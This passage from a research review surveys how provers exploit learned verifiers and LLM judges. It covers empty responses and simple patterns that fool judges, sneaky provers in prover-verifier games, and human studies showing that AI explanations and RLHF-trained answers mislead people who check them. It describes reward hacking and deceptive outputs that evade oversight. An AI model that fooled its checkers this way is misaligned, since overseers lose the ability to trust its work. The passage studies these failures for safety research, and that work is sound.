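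Fixed rules can do some of this work for the judge. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, train one model to write problems, with solutions, that another model fails to solve. Without a check, the problem-writer would get the most reward for impossible problems, so they give it no reward unless the problem passes a fixed filter, which rejects missing answers and trivial copies, and then a language-model judge. The second model's accuracy across several mathematics tests rose from 56.8% to 69.0% when it trained on the accepted problems, so invalid ones evidently didn't overwhelm the training. However, an invalid problem that gets past the judge still earns the full reward, because nobody can solve it, so the problem-writer now has an incentive to fool the judge.

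### Scoring verifiers and judges that write

Some evidence suggests that the way a learned verifier delivers its verdict affects how easily a prover can exploit it. According to V and colleagues, a scoring verifier takes little compute to run but tends to work only in the subject it learned, whereas a judge that writes out its assessment can use everything the language model knows and gives reasons that people can inspect. They warn that training such a judge on synthetic critiques can leave it open to exploitation, because it may learn cues that merely correlate with correct solutions.

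Huang and colleagues make the most direct comparison between writing judges and scoring verifiers. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, simple patterns fooled the writing judges in up to 77.9% of cases, while the scoring verifiers stayed robust. When Huang and colleagues used both as training rewards, the fine-tuned writing judge's reward diverged from true accuracy at about step 450, but the prover did not exploit the scoring verifier.

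Verifiers that output scores can still be misled. In the attack by Tiwari and colleagues on process reward models, a prover learned to raise the models' scores with solutions that were almost all wrong. Judges can also fail without writing out any reasoning. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, general-purpose judges answered only yes or no, and many of them still accepted empty responses. Asking for reasoning first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the average false-acceptance rate of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge from 66.8% to 50.9%, but raised that of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge from 12.6% to 40.4%.

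Whether a verifier errs by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting correct ones may matter more than the form of its output. Gupta and Joshi report that a reward model for mathematics, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of correct ones, which gives a J of 0.59. The judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers has a similar J of 0.50, but the reward model leaves a prover far fewer wrong answers to exploit. The researchers measured the 2.0% on wrong answers they made by corrupting other answers, so a trained prover might fool the reward model more often.

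Accuracy on a fixed test is also a weak guide to how well a verifier works as a reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made the prover worse, and judges with 92% or more improved it. But they also describe a judge that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker on a fixed test and improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Another method, which consults a small judge only when the rule-based checker rejects an answer, gained 2.6 to 2.8 points with 6% more time per step. It recovers correct answers in unusual formats but doesn't protect the judge from empty responses, which also fail the rules and are passed to it.

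### When the prover gets better

A judge that works at the start of training may fail later simply because the prover's mistakes have become harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as it judged stronger models. If such a verifier accepted 90% of correct answers throughout, its J (the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong ones it accepts) would fall from 0.58 to 0.07, and its verdicts would barely separate right from wrong.

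Zhou and colleagues tested whether the decline depended on their set-up. They used Qwen2.5-72B to judge the answers of 15 models and tried two other prompts, one of which told the judge to solve the problem before giving a verdict. The decline appeared with both prompts and with a 235-billion-parameter judge, so a better prompt or a larger judge is unlikely to remove it.

A strong model's mistakes probably occur on harder problems, because the model gets the easy ones right, and sit among more competent steps. Gupta and Joshi found that the judge also had trouble recognising correct answers to hard problems. It rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. J therefore varies from problem to problem. If the judge also accepted more than 51% of wrong answers in the hardest quarter, J would be negative there, and training would push the prover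 towards wrong answers on those problems.

The figures compare different models rather than one model at different stages of training. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has measured the decline directly during reinforcement learning, and that it remains a hypothesis for judges with a reference answer. These judges can compare final answers without following the argument, so a stronger prover should gain less from better-written mistakes.

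Training a judge on the prover's latest solutions is one way to keep it up to date. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a single 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to do both jobs, writing programs and judging them in pairs. Test cases determine whether each program is correct, which gives the prover its reward and the judge its labels. The judge's verdicts are never used to reward the prover, but the two share all their weights, so training can still raise the total reward without improving either skill.

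Singh and colleagues found two such collapses. In the first, the judge gave every program a middling score. They convert its scores of 1 to 10 to a scale from 0 to 1, on which a correct program should get 1 and a wrong one 0. If the reward is one minus the distance from the right score, a score of 0.5 always earns 0.5. A judge that can't yet tell right from wrong would earn the same on average by guessing 0 or 1, but with more risk. Their remedy was to pay nothing unless the score is within 0.2 of the right one:

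reward for one program = 1 − |score − label| if |score − label| ≤ 0.2, otherwise 0

A score of 0.5 now earns no reward, while a guess of 0 or 1 still earns 0.5 on average, so the judge has to commit to a verdict. As a side effect, its scores can't be used as probabilities, because a judge that is 60% sure a solution is correct earns the most by giving it full marks.

The judge trains only on pairs with at least one correct program because of the second collapse, into empty programs that are easy to judge.

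Comparing solutions in pairs addresses a weakness of judging them one at a time. An untrained Qwen judge gave full marks to 12 of 16 programs for one problem and chose one that was too slow to pass. When it compared the programs side by side, it chose one with a faster method. After training, the model solved 53.9% of the problems in one coding test when it chose among 16 of its own programs by comparing them. A model that Singh and colleagues trained to judge programs one at a time solved 47.4%.

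They also trained a version whose judge learned from programs the original model wrote before training. It did worse on every coding test than the version that judged its own latest programs. That fits the decline that Zhou and colleagues measured, since a judge trained only on the original model's mistakes is unprepared for the new mistakes that appear during training.

The prover in this method has no reason to fool the judge, so the results show only that the judge can keep pace with an honest prover. A dishonest prover could submit two wrong programs. The judge never trains on such pairs, so it may learn to assume that if one program is wrong, the other is right.

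## Separating the solver from the explainer

Training a prover against a verifier can lower the prover's accuracy even when the verifier works well, because the prover's solutions have to be easy to check as well as correct. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI call the lost accuracy the legibility tax. They measured it by training the same model without a verifier, using only a program that rewarded correct final answers. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee report accuracy of about 60% for OpenAI's game and 80% for correctness-only training. OpenAI states that the game kept half of the accuracy gain from correctness-only training. Together these figures imply that the model started at about 40%.

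The model trained only for correctness could write whatever helped it reach the answer. As training went on, it solved each problem in several ways within one solution, and its text became longer and largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Solving a problem repeatedly can improve accuracy. If each of three independent derivations is right 70% of the time, the majority answer is right at least 78% of the time. But a small verifier may give a low score to a text in which one derivation contradicts the other two. Because OpenAI's main reward penalises low-scoring solutions even when they are correct, the prover learns to avoid methods that produce correct answers but low scores.

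The size of the tax depends partly on when training stops. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate and its solutions were more readable, but they knew of no principled way to choose when to stop.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* provides some evidence of a similar trade-off. Across 12 reasoning models, accuracy had a correlation of −0.39 with transfer score, the average accuracy of two small models that continue from part of a model's reasoning. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th on transfer. But Kimi-K2-Thinking, joint third on accuracy, came first, and the correlation calculated from the published overall rankings is only about −0.17. The models come from different developers, so the comparison can't show that any of them would become less accurate if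 its reasoning were clearer.

### A fixed solver and a translator

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their estimate of the tax was too pessimistic, because their prover had to find the answer and justify it in the same text. They suggested training one model to solve problems and another to turn the first model's working into a justification that people can check. They also worried that rewarding a model for how its own working looks could teach it to hide its intentions in that working.

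In February 2026, Kim and Lee published a game built on this idea. They first trained Llama-2-7b-chat to solve school maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They then froze this solver and collected 16 of its solutions to each problem. A second copy of Llama, the translator, rewrites those solutions in one of two roles. The faithful translator writes a clear, step-by-step version that ends with the solver's answer. The sneaky translator is also given the true answer and writes a convincing solution that ends with a wrong one. The verifier, Qwen2-1.5B, reads the problem and the translation but not the solver's original working, and learns from labels to predict whether the final answer is right.

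Training alternates between the verifier and the translator for eight rounds, as in checkability training. Kim and Lee doubled the weight with each round in the verifier's training data, rather than weighting earlier rounds equally, so the latest translations always make up more than half.

The translation counts as "faithful" if its final answer matches the solver's. The instructions also ask the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward doesn't check this, so the translator could invent a new derivation. That is acceptable if the reader only wants to know whether the answer is right, since a proof can be valid however it was found, but not if the reader wants to know how the solver reached the answer. Kirchner and colleagues also separate these two aims, and call the second one explainability.

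Kim and Lee prove a version of OpenAI's theorem for their game. When the verifier commits first, the players are at equilibrium exactly when the translator is faithful and the verifier is complete and sound. Unlike OpenAI's proof, theirs has to cover problems that the solver gets wrong. On these, the faithful translator has to argue for a wrong answer, and its reward in the theorem increases with how convincing it is, so both translators are rewarded for fooling the verifier. The theorem still holds because a perfectly sound verifier would reject both.

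### The reward when the solver is wrong

A verifier in training isn't perfectly sound, and the reward that Kim and Lee used in practice differs from the one in the theorem. The translator writes four versions of each solution in a given role, and the verifier's scores for them are normalized to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A version earns −2 if its score is average or below, or if it breaks its role, meaning that the faithful translator changed the solver's answer or the sneaky translator gave the correct one.

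An above-average version that fits its role earns its rescaled score, except that the faithful translator earns minus that score when the solver's answer is wrong. For example, a faithful translation that scores 1.5 earns 1.5 when the solver is right and −1.5 when the solver is wrong. The table applies these rules to four versions that fit their roles.

| Rescaled verifier score | Sneaky translator | Faithful translator, solver right | Faithful translator, solver wrong |
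|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| −0.2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.4 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The flat penalty largely cancels the sign change, which seems meant to stop the faithful translator from making wrong answers convincing. With four versions, a rescaled score can't exceed about 1.7, so even the most convincing translation of a wrong answer loses less than the 2 points that every unconvincing one loses. The translator does best on a wrong answer when its score is just above average.

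The training algorithm compares each version's reward with the average reward of the other three. In the last column, this makes the version that scored 0.2 more likely, leaves the probability of the one that scored 1.4 unchanged, and makes the two least convincing versions less likely. On balance, the translator still learns to avoid translations that the verifier rates as unconvincing, although the pressure is weaker than when the solver is right.

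OpenAI's main reward has the same sign change, but with a smaller flat penalty and no fixed spread of scores, so a very convincing wrong solution could reduce the helpful prover's reward more than an unconvincing one. Kim and Lee report no run without the sign change, so its effect in practice is unknown. The faithful translator isn't told whether the solver was right either, so it could only learn to hold back where the solver's working looks suspicious.

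### What the accuracy figures show

Kim and Lee tested their models on 1,024 new problems.

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Decoupled game (solver and faithful translator) | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. That alone almost guarantees the result in the third row, because changing about two answers in 1,024 can move the accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The translator's instructions also included the solver's final answer and a requirement to end with it, so a translator that wrote gibberish and then copied the number would have done just as well on this test.

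The decoupled game therefore removes the tax from the answers by design, but the tax could reappear in translation. If the solver finds a right answer but the translator can't write a version that the verifier accepts, the user gets a false rejection, which the accuracy figures don't count.

The 22.3% is also a weak baseline. The ordinary game kept only about 27% of the gain from correctness-only training, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment. Besides the conflict between the two goals, Kim and Lee suggest the gain may also have shrunk because their ordinary prover had no room to reason before writing its proof. The solver could write up to 2,048 tokens of rough working that the verifier never saw, while the verifier judged everything the ordinary prover wrote. A fairer comparison would let the ordinary prover make private notes first. If its accuracy then rose to nearly 57%, the missing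 space would explain most of the gap, and a separate solver might be unnecessary. Kim and Lee leave this experiment to future work.

Some independent evidence suggests that the two goals conflict. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution*, Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write reasoning that other models can follow. They cut a model's reasoning off after 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and had three "listener" models finish each piece. The model earned reward for every listener that reached the same answer as the model, whether or not that answer was right.

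Training with this reward alone lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy on four reasoning tests by 3.2 points on average. Training only for correctness raised accuracy by about 2.8 points, but a language model rated the resulting reasoning the least readable of the versions compared. Training on the sum of the two rewards left accuracy about 1.5 points below the original model's, and the correctness part of the reward stopped improving during training.

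Training for the two goals one after the other worked better. Sivakumaran and colleagues first trained the model with the listener reward, then fine-tuned it on only its final answers, not its reasoning. Accuracy ended 1.8 points above the original model's, about two-thirds of the gain from correctness-only training, and the reasoning was rated slightly more readable than before. Separating the goals therefore reduced the loss in accuracy but did not eliminate it. These differences are small, and no model in the experiment tried to mislead the listeners.

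Their models also had to write reasoning that the answer depends on, which is a stricter meaning of "faithful" than Kim and Lee's. They tested this by inserting mistakes into the reasoning and checking whether the answer changed. After the two-stage training, the answer changed somewhat more often than it did with the original model. A model that copied an answer and wrote a new explanation for it would fail this test.

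### Shorter translations and missing steps

Kim and Lee judged legibility from samples and did no experiments with people. They observed that the faithful translations generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds. In one of the problems they print, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the task is to find how many it lent in total. The answer is 42 + 126 = 168.

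The faithful translation from before training is wordy, but it includes that addition. The one from round 8 omits it, giving yesterday's 42 and today's 3 × 42 = 126, then "Answer: 168". The sneaky translation from round 8 gives the same two figures but ends with 126. The two round 8 texts differ mainly in the last number, so a verifier that accepts one and rejects the other has to notice the word "total" and do the sum itself. Such a verifier need not reward a translator for writing the sum out.

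This is a single easy problem, but it shows why length is a poor measure of how easy a solution is to check. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* points out that a solution with only "the answer is 5" would be as short as possible and contain no reasoning to check. In its tests, Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest reasoning, averaging 686 tokens, but ranked only seventh for how much its reasoning helped weaker models. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens and ranked second.

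Reasoning that helps weaker models continue also seems to help them check. The researchers had a stronger model insert a wrong answer into mathematical reasoning and carry it through to the end, then asked small models to judge the result. When the small model Phi-3-Mini rejected reasoning, it was more often right if the reasoning came from a model with a higher transfer score. The correlation across models was 0.90, or 0.84 after controlling for length. On graduate-level science questions, the correlation disappeared after controlling for length, probably because the small models lacked the facts they needed. The evidence is correlational, and the model that inserted the errors was not trained to fool the checker.

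The other sign of progress in Kim and Lee's game is that the sneaky translator needed more training steps in round 2 than in round 1 before its wrong solutions scored as highly as the faithful translator's versions of correct ones. This suggests that the verifier became more robust, but one model again played both roles, and Kim and Lee did not separately attack the finished verifier.

### A clear explanation of a wrong answer

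The trained solver still gets 43% of the test problems wrong, and the faithful translator has to present each wrong answer as clearly as it can. The untrained solver's answer to the library problem was 126, and a short, faithful translation of its working would be almost identical to the sneaky translation from round 8. The verifier can't treat a faithful translation of a wrong solution more leniently than a sneaky one, because the text may be the same.

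Translation can also remove reasons to doubt an answer, such as a solver contradicting itself or getting different results from two methods. The translator is told to write a clean version that keeps the answer, and the verifier never sees the original.

The solver's mistakes may still improve the verifier's training, because they make each role's style a less reliable sign of whether a solution is correct. If the solver is right on about 57% of the verifier's training problems and every sneaky solution is wrong, a verifier that only recognised the roles would be right about 78% of the time. To do better, it has to learn something about the solutions themselves. Kim and Lee didn't test whether it does.

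Their results also omit how often the verifier accepts translations of the solver's mistakes, which matters more to a user than the accuracy of the translated answers. Suppose the solver is right 57% of the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of translated right answers and 5% of translated wrong ones. About 96% of the accepted solutions would then be correct. If clearer writing raised the acceptance of wrong answers to 30%, only about 80% would be correct, even with the same solver and an equally faithful translator.

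## OpenAI's test of whether people could check the solutions

A solution that a small model can check easily may still be hard for a person to check. Kim and Lee (2026) leave human evaluation of their translations to future work. Kirchner and colleagues paid contractors to judge solutions from OpenAI's checkability training, first in a pilot with 10 people and then in a main study with 75.

The training could make the helpful prover's solutions easier for people to judge. It could also enable the sneaky prover to fool people in addition to the small verifier, and it could produce a verifier whose advice makes people better checkers. The main study tested whether people judged the helpful prover's solutions better. People saw the sneaky prover's solutions only in the pilot, which Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Nobody in either study saw the verifier's verdicts.

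### Forty-five seconds per solution

In the main study, a contractor saw a school maths problem with one worked solution and had 45 seconds to mark the solution correct or incorrect. Contractors could not use scratch paper, a calculator, ChatGPT or the internet. Kirchner and colleagues told them to judge the solution rather than its final answer, to overlook clumsy language, and to guess from what they had read if time ran out. The researchers also said that contractors might not have time to read everything, and that this was deliberate.

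One task asked for the weight of a container holding five animals. The solution is correct, although it includes the claim that "the pink frog is a green toad". The problem and solution total about 230 words plus a chain of sums, so anyone who finished in 45 seconds had to read about 300 words a minute and had no time to check anything.

Kirchner and colleagues took problems from the GSM8K test set and solutions from the original prover, the helpful prover at the end of each round, and a prover trained only for correct answers, after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps. For each problem and version of the prover, they kept up to one correct and one incorrect solution. They dropped problems that yielded only one kind, about a third of the problems in each round, even with 128 solutions to choose from.

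OpenAI assigned the solutions to contractors at random, which spreads the effects of practice and tiredness across the versions. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from every version, so a contractor who accepted everything would score 50% on each, however accurate the prover was. Contractors worked for at most four hours, were paid the same however well they judged, and never learned whether their judgments were right.

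The study produced 15,983 judgements, about 213 per contractor. Kirchner and colleagues excluded four contractors whose accuracy they could not distinguish from guessing. With 213 judgements and the usual 5% significance threshold, those contractors would have had an accuracy below about 57%. Excluding them raises average accuracy but does not favour any version of the prover, because every contractor judged all of them.

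If the judgements were split equally among ten versions, each version would have about 1,600, and an accuracy of 80% would have a sampling error of about one percentage point. The true error is larger because the same people judged many solutions and the same problems recur. The helpful prover's solutions also all came from one training run, so more judgements would not show whether a second run would give the same results.

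Dropping a third of the problems may have biased the comparison slightly. When a prover solves a problem every time, there is no incorrect solution to show, so a more accurate prover tends to lose more of its easy problems, and contractors judge it on harder ones. This would hide some of any improvement in the later helpful provers and make solutions from the prover trained only for correctness look harder to check than they were.

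### The cost of training only for correct answers

Contractors could reliably tell the original prover's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. They were slower and less accurate when the prover had been trained only for correctness. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so the rate on the less optimised solutions was probably no higher than about 25%.

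The loss was greatest on problems the prover could not solve reliably, which is where checking its solutions is most useful.

Length may explain part of the loss. At about 8,000 training steps, the prover's solutions became long enough to hit the length limit, and its accuracy dropped sharply. Contractors judged solutions from 1,000 steps earlier, which were probably already long. A hurried reader may misjudge a long solution because it is confusing or because there isn't time to finish it, and the study doesn't separate these causes. The time measurements don't help much because they cover only correct judgements and can't exceed 45 seconds, so they leave out everyone who ran out of time and guessed wrong.

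The scoring may also have counted some reasonable judgements as errors. A contractor told to judge the solution rather than the answer could fairly reject an unintelligible text that ended with the right number. Kirchner and colleagues describe only one label, whether the final answer matched the stored one, and by that label the rejection is a mistake. It would still be a sign of poor legibility, but it wouldn't mean that the contractor had accepted a wrong answer.

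False acceptances matter most for resistance to misleading solutions, but mean accuracy combines them with false rejections. Suppose a contractor misjudged 15% of solutions at first and 30% later. The contractor might now accept 45% of wrong solutions instead of 15%, or might accept no more wrong solutions than before but reject 45% of correct ones. Mean accuracy would be the same in both cases.

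### Whether the helpful prover became easier to check

Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly over successive rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions as well as the original prover's, although the helpful prover solved many more problems. This is the best evidence that training against a small model produces solutions people can check.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites this result as a finding that the training makes solutions easier for time-limited people to check. The final solutions were easier to check than those from earlier rounds or from correctness-only training, but no easier than the original prover's. People's accuracy rose over the rounds and ended at the original level, so the first round of reinforcement learning, against a weak verifier, must have made the helpful prover's solutions harder to check. Later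 rounds reversed this.

The solutions probably became easier to check again because the verifiers improved. A prover that had barely changed would also write as clearly as the original, but the provers in later rounds had trained for longer. If further training alone made solutions harder to read, contractors should have done worse in those rounds.

The comparison with correctness-only training is harder to interpret because the prover trained that way was also more accurate. A fairer test would stop its training when it solved as many problems as the helpful prover, then ask people to judge solutions from both. If people found the two equally clear, the verifier would account for less of the original difference in clarity.

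OpenAI presents the method as a way to rely less on human judgements of legibility, and it used none in the training rewards. But the original prover had learned from human-written derivations, so it already wrote in a way that people could follow. The small verifier only had to keep it from drifting from that style, which is easier than teaching a model to write clearly. Kirchner and colleagues also trained a model that had not learned from these derivations, but they report no human judgements of its solutions.

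They also ran the main study on solutions from only one training run, in which the verifier was a thousandth of the prover's size. Their human data on a verifier as large as the prover come from the pilot, and they didn't ask anyone to judge solutions from training with the correctness-gated reward. So there is little evidence about what size of verifier is a good stand-in for a person.

All the incorrect solutions in the main study were mistakes by the helpful prover, which was trained to give correct solutions. That training may have made the mistakes easier to spot, because the prover's reward was lowest for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. Contractors could then have scored better on the wrong solutions without the correct ones becoming any clearer. That would still help readers, but only when the prover is trained to be helpful.

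### The pilot with misleading solutions

Kirchner and colleagues write in their abstract that people's accuracy falls over training when they check the sneaky prover's solutions. This claim depends entirely on the pilot, in which ten contractors had one minute per solution and judged the rounds in order from round 0 over a month. The main study avoided the problem of a fixed order by mixing the rounds, but it included no sneaky solutions.

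Contractors correctly labelled a comparatively high share of the sneaky solutions, but that share fell over the rounds. They labelled later rounds at later dates, so a change in the contractors would look the same as a change in the solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the data, which would have raised and lowered accuracy respectively.

| Possible change in the contractors over the month | Effect on their accuracy in later rounds | What it would mean for the measured fall |
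|---|---|---|
| They got better with practice | Higher | The sneaky solutions became harder to catch than the fall suggests |
| They got tired or bored | Lower | The real fall was smaller, or there was none |
| They became readier to accept solutions | Lower, if most solutions were wrong | The real fall was smaller, or there was none |

The last row depends on the mix of solutions. Kirchner and colleagues describe balancing correct and incorrect solutions in the main study but not in the pilot, and a well-trained sneaky prover writes few correct ones. Suppose a contractor at first accepts 80% of correct solutions and rejects 80% of wrong ones, then becomes more trusting and accepts 90% of correct ones but rejects only 70% of wrong ones. The contractor's accuracy stays at 80% on a balanced set but falls to 70% on a set of only wrong solutions.

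The same ten people also judged solutions from three rounds of the provers trained only to be convincing, and their accuracy did not change significantly. If tiredness alone had caused the fall in accuracy on sneaky solutions, it should have lowered accuracy here too, so this result is weak evidence against that explanation. With only ten people, the test could have missed a moderate change, and a real gain in legibility could have offset the effect of tiredness. For the same reasons, the result is poor evidence that training for convincingness does nothing for human readers.

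The pilot also gives some evidence that a solution can fool the small model without fooling people. In the early rounds, the sneaky prover met its verifier's standard for convincing solutions, but contractors caught more of those solutions than of later ones. The early solution that discussed the meaning of "lemonade" shows why, since it scored highly with the verifier but a person can reject it without doing any arithmetic.

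A direct test of transfer would be whether, among wrong solutions from the same round, people accept those with high verifier scores more often than those with low scores. Kirchner and colleagues report only the average for each round, which isn't enough to tell.

### Subtler flaws or fewer of them

Kirchner and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to flaws that became more localised and harder to spot. Even if the fall was real, it could have happened without the flaws becoming harder to recognise, because having fewer flaws is enough to lower accuracy under a time limit.

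Suppose a solution has ten equal portions and the reader gets through seven before time runs out. If one randomly chosen portion contains a flaw, the reader never sees it 30% of the time. If three portions contain flaws, the chance that all of them are in the unread part is

1/120 ≈ 0.8%.

A sneaky prover that went from making three blatant mistakes to making one equally blatant mistake would therefore fool many more hurried readers, though readers with enough time to read everything would catch the error in either case.

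A tiny classifier could tell the two roles apart in the first round but not in the last, which shows that the style of the solutions also changed. If the early sneaky solutions looked odd to people too, contractors could have rejected them without following the mathematics. Their accuracy would then fall once that cue was gone, even if the errors were no harder to find.

Researchers could separate these explanations by inserting the same mistake into solutions written in the early and late styles, then giving some readers a minute and others unlimited time. If the late style still fooled readers with unlimited time, the time limit could not be the explanation.

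### Hurried readers and easy problems

The time limit made grade-school word problems hard enough that people made mistakes. Without it, most adults could have checked the solutions, and the study would have had little to measure. Kirchner and colleagues hope the method will help people check models more capable than themselves, so the contractors' lack of time stands in for a lack of ability.

A time limit is an imperfect substitute for a lack of knowledge. A shorter solution helps a person who is short of time, but a person who doesn't know the subject may need a longer one that explains each step. The contractors could understand every sentence in a solution about paint or firewood, and only lacked the time to check them all. They might not understand a proof in an unfamiliar field however long they looked at it. Solutions that are easier for hurried readers to check may therefore not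 be easier for people who lack the knowledge.

People can also catch wrong solutions to easy problems by solving the problems themselves. The puzzle about Shawna's father takes two multiplications, so a contractor can work out 45, see that the solution gives 75, and reject it without reading the reasoning. Contractors were told that they didn't need to solve the problems, but nothing prevented them from doing so. On problems that people can't solve, they would have to rely on the solution itself, and a misleading one would probably convince them more often than in the pilot.

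The ban on calculators and scratch paper, by contrast, made errors harder to catch. One of the late sneaky solutions gave 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25, an error that is hard to catch by mental arithmetic in under a minute but easy with a calculator. A professional checking important work would have both tools and time. The pilot may therefore overestimate people's resistance on hard subjects and underestimate it on school arithmetic.

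### Advice that nobody received

Contractors in both studies judged the solutions unaided. The robust verifiers didn't give them scores or point out suspicious steps, so any improvement in the contractors' judgement came from changes in the solutions. The studies give no evidence that a robust verifier makes people better at checking solutions. Kirchner and colleagues leave it to future work to find out which kinds of assistance would help people.

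The gap matters because a hostile prover has no reason to write clearly. A person checking its solutions would need the verifier's help, and how much it helps depends on how the person uses it. Suppose a contractor accepts 30% of wrong solutions, the verifier accepts 10%, and their errors are independent. Then 3% of wrong solutions get through if the contractor accepts only those that both approve, compared with 10% if the contractor follows the verifier alone.

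If a sneaky prover finds a weakness and the verifier accepts all of its wrong solutions, following the verifier lets all of them through. Requiring both approvals lets 30% through, the same as the contractor would accept alone. But requiring both also rejects more correct solutions. If each rejects 10% of them, the pair rejects 19%.

An experiment on such advice would have to include solutions that fool the verifier, and record how often people overrule it when it is wrong.

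## Other experiments with people checking AI arguments

OpenAI's contractors could have worked out most of the answers themselves, and nobody gave them advice that might be wrong. People who ask a language model hard questions often can't work out the answers themselves, and the model's advice might be wrong. Other researchers have tested people on problems they couldn't solve and with advisers who were trying to deceive them.

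### Problems people cannot solve

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high-school graduates to judge the reasoning model DeepSeek R1's answers to questions from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

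The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The other four groups also saw, respectively, R1's full working, a summary of that working, a supporting argument that another model wrote afterwards, and arguments both for and against the answer.

| What people saw besides the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
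| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Summary of the working | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| A case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| The full working | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

People who saw only the answer did little better than guessing. A model had to argue for each answer, right or wrong, as Kim and Lee's faithful translator must. Its arguments made people much more likely to accept correct answers and slightly more likely to accept wrong ones.

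Palod and colleagues conclude that a model's working persuades people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right from wrong. Their figures support this poorly. Seeing the full working raised people's acceptance of correct answers by about 15 points and did not change their acceptance of wrong ones, so it helped them tell the two apart as well as the two-sided arguments did. Each percentage also comes from only about 100 judgements, so a seven-point gap between two groups, such as the one between 46.9% and 54.2%, is about what chance alone would produce. People accepted roughly half of the wrong answers in every condition, which is a firmer result.

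Participants' sense of having understood was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. When they rated R1's working as helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, although only about 55% of those answers were right, judging from the published rates. When they found the working unhelpful, they accepted 36% of the answers, and about 44% were right.

Participants also said beforehand whether they could solve each problem. Among those who then saw only the answer, people who said they knew the solution judged correctly 80% of the time, compared with 47% for people who said they couldn't solve the problem. These subgroups are small, but the difference fits the idea that OpenAI's contractors caught many wrong solutions by doing the calculations themselves.

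### Advice that is sometimes wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured how people use advice from a fallible model. They asked 80 crowdworkers to each judge whether 20 claims were true, and half of the claims were false. The claims came from a game in which players write statements based on Wikipedia to fool other players. Some participants saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation, and others saw ten Wikipedia passages retrieved by a search system. There was no time limit.

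On average, people were right 74% of the time with the explanation, 73% with the passages and 59% without help. They took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half with the passages. But these averages combine the claims that ChatGPT got right with those it got wrong.

| What people saw besides the claim | Accuracy where ChatGPT was right | Accuracy where ChatGPT was wrong |
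|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people followed it 65% of the time and did worse than people with no help. Showing people both the passages and the explanation was not significantly better than showing them the explanation alone, and it took them as long as reading only the passages.

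Whether the explanation is worth having depends on how often the model is right. It beat the passages by 8 points where ChatGPT was right and lost by 19 where it was wrong. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, the explanation would give better results only when the model was right on more than

19 / (8 + 19) ≈ 70%

of claims. ChatGPT was right on 78%, so the explanation came out slightly ahead. A sneaky prover writes only wrong solutions, and against one of those only the right-hand column of the table matters.

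When people did resist a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT said it was false that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. ChatGPT wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but a model rewarded for convincing people would have a reason to hide such contradictions.

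### Arguments trained for approval

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns to predict how people would rate a response and the chatbot is trained to produce responses with high predicted ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch, even when the models aren't told to mislead.

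The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and defend its choice between two answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five freelancers judged the answers, with three minutes for each. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so reading a whole one in that time would have required a speed of well over 1,000 words a minute. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run their own tests. Each group judged responses to 250 questions from before and after training, and was paid more for correct judgements.

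| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Judging errors before | Judging errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
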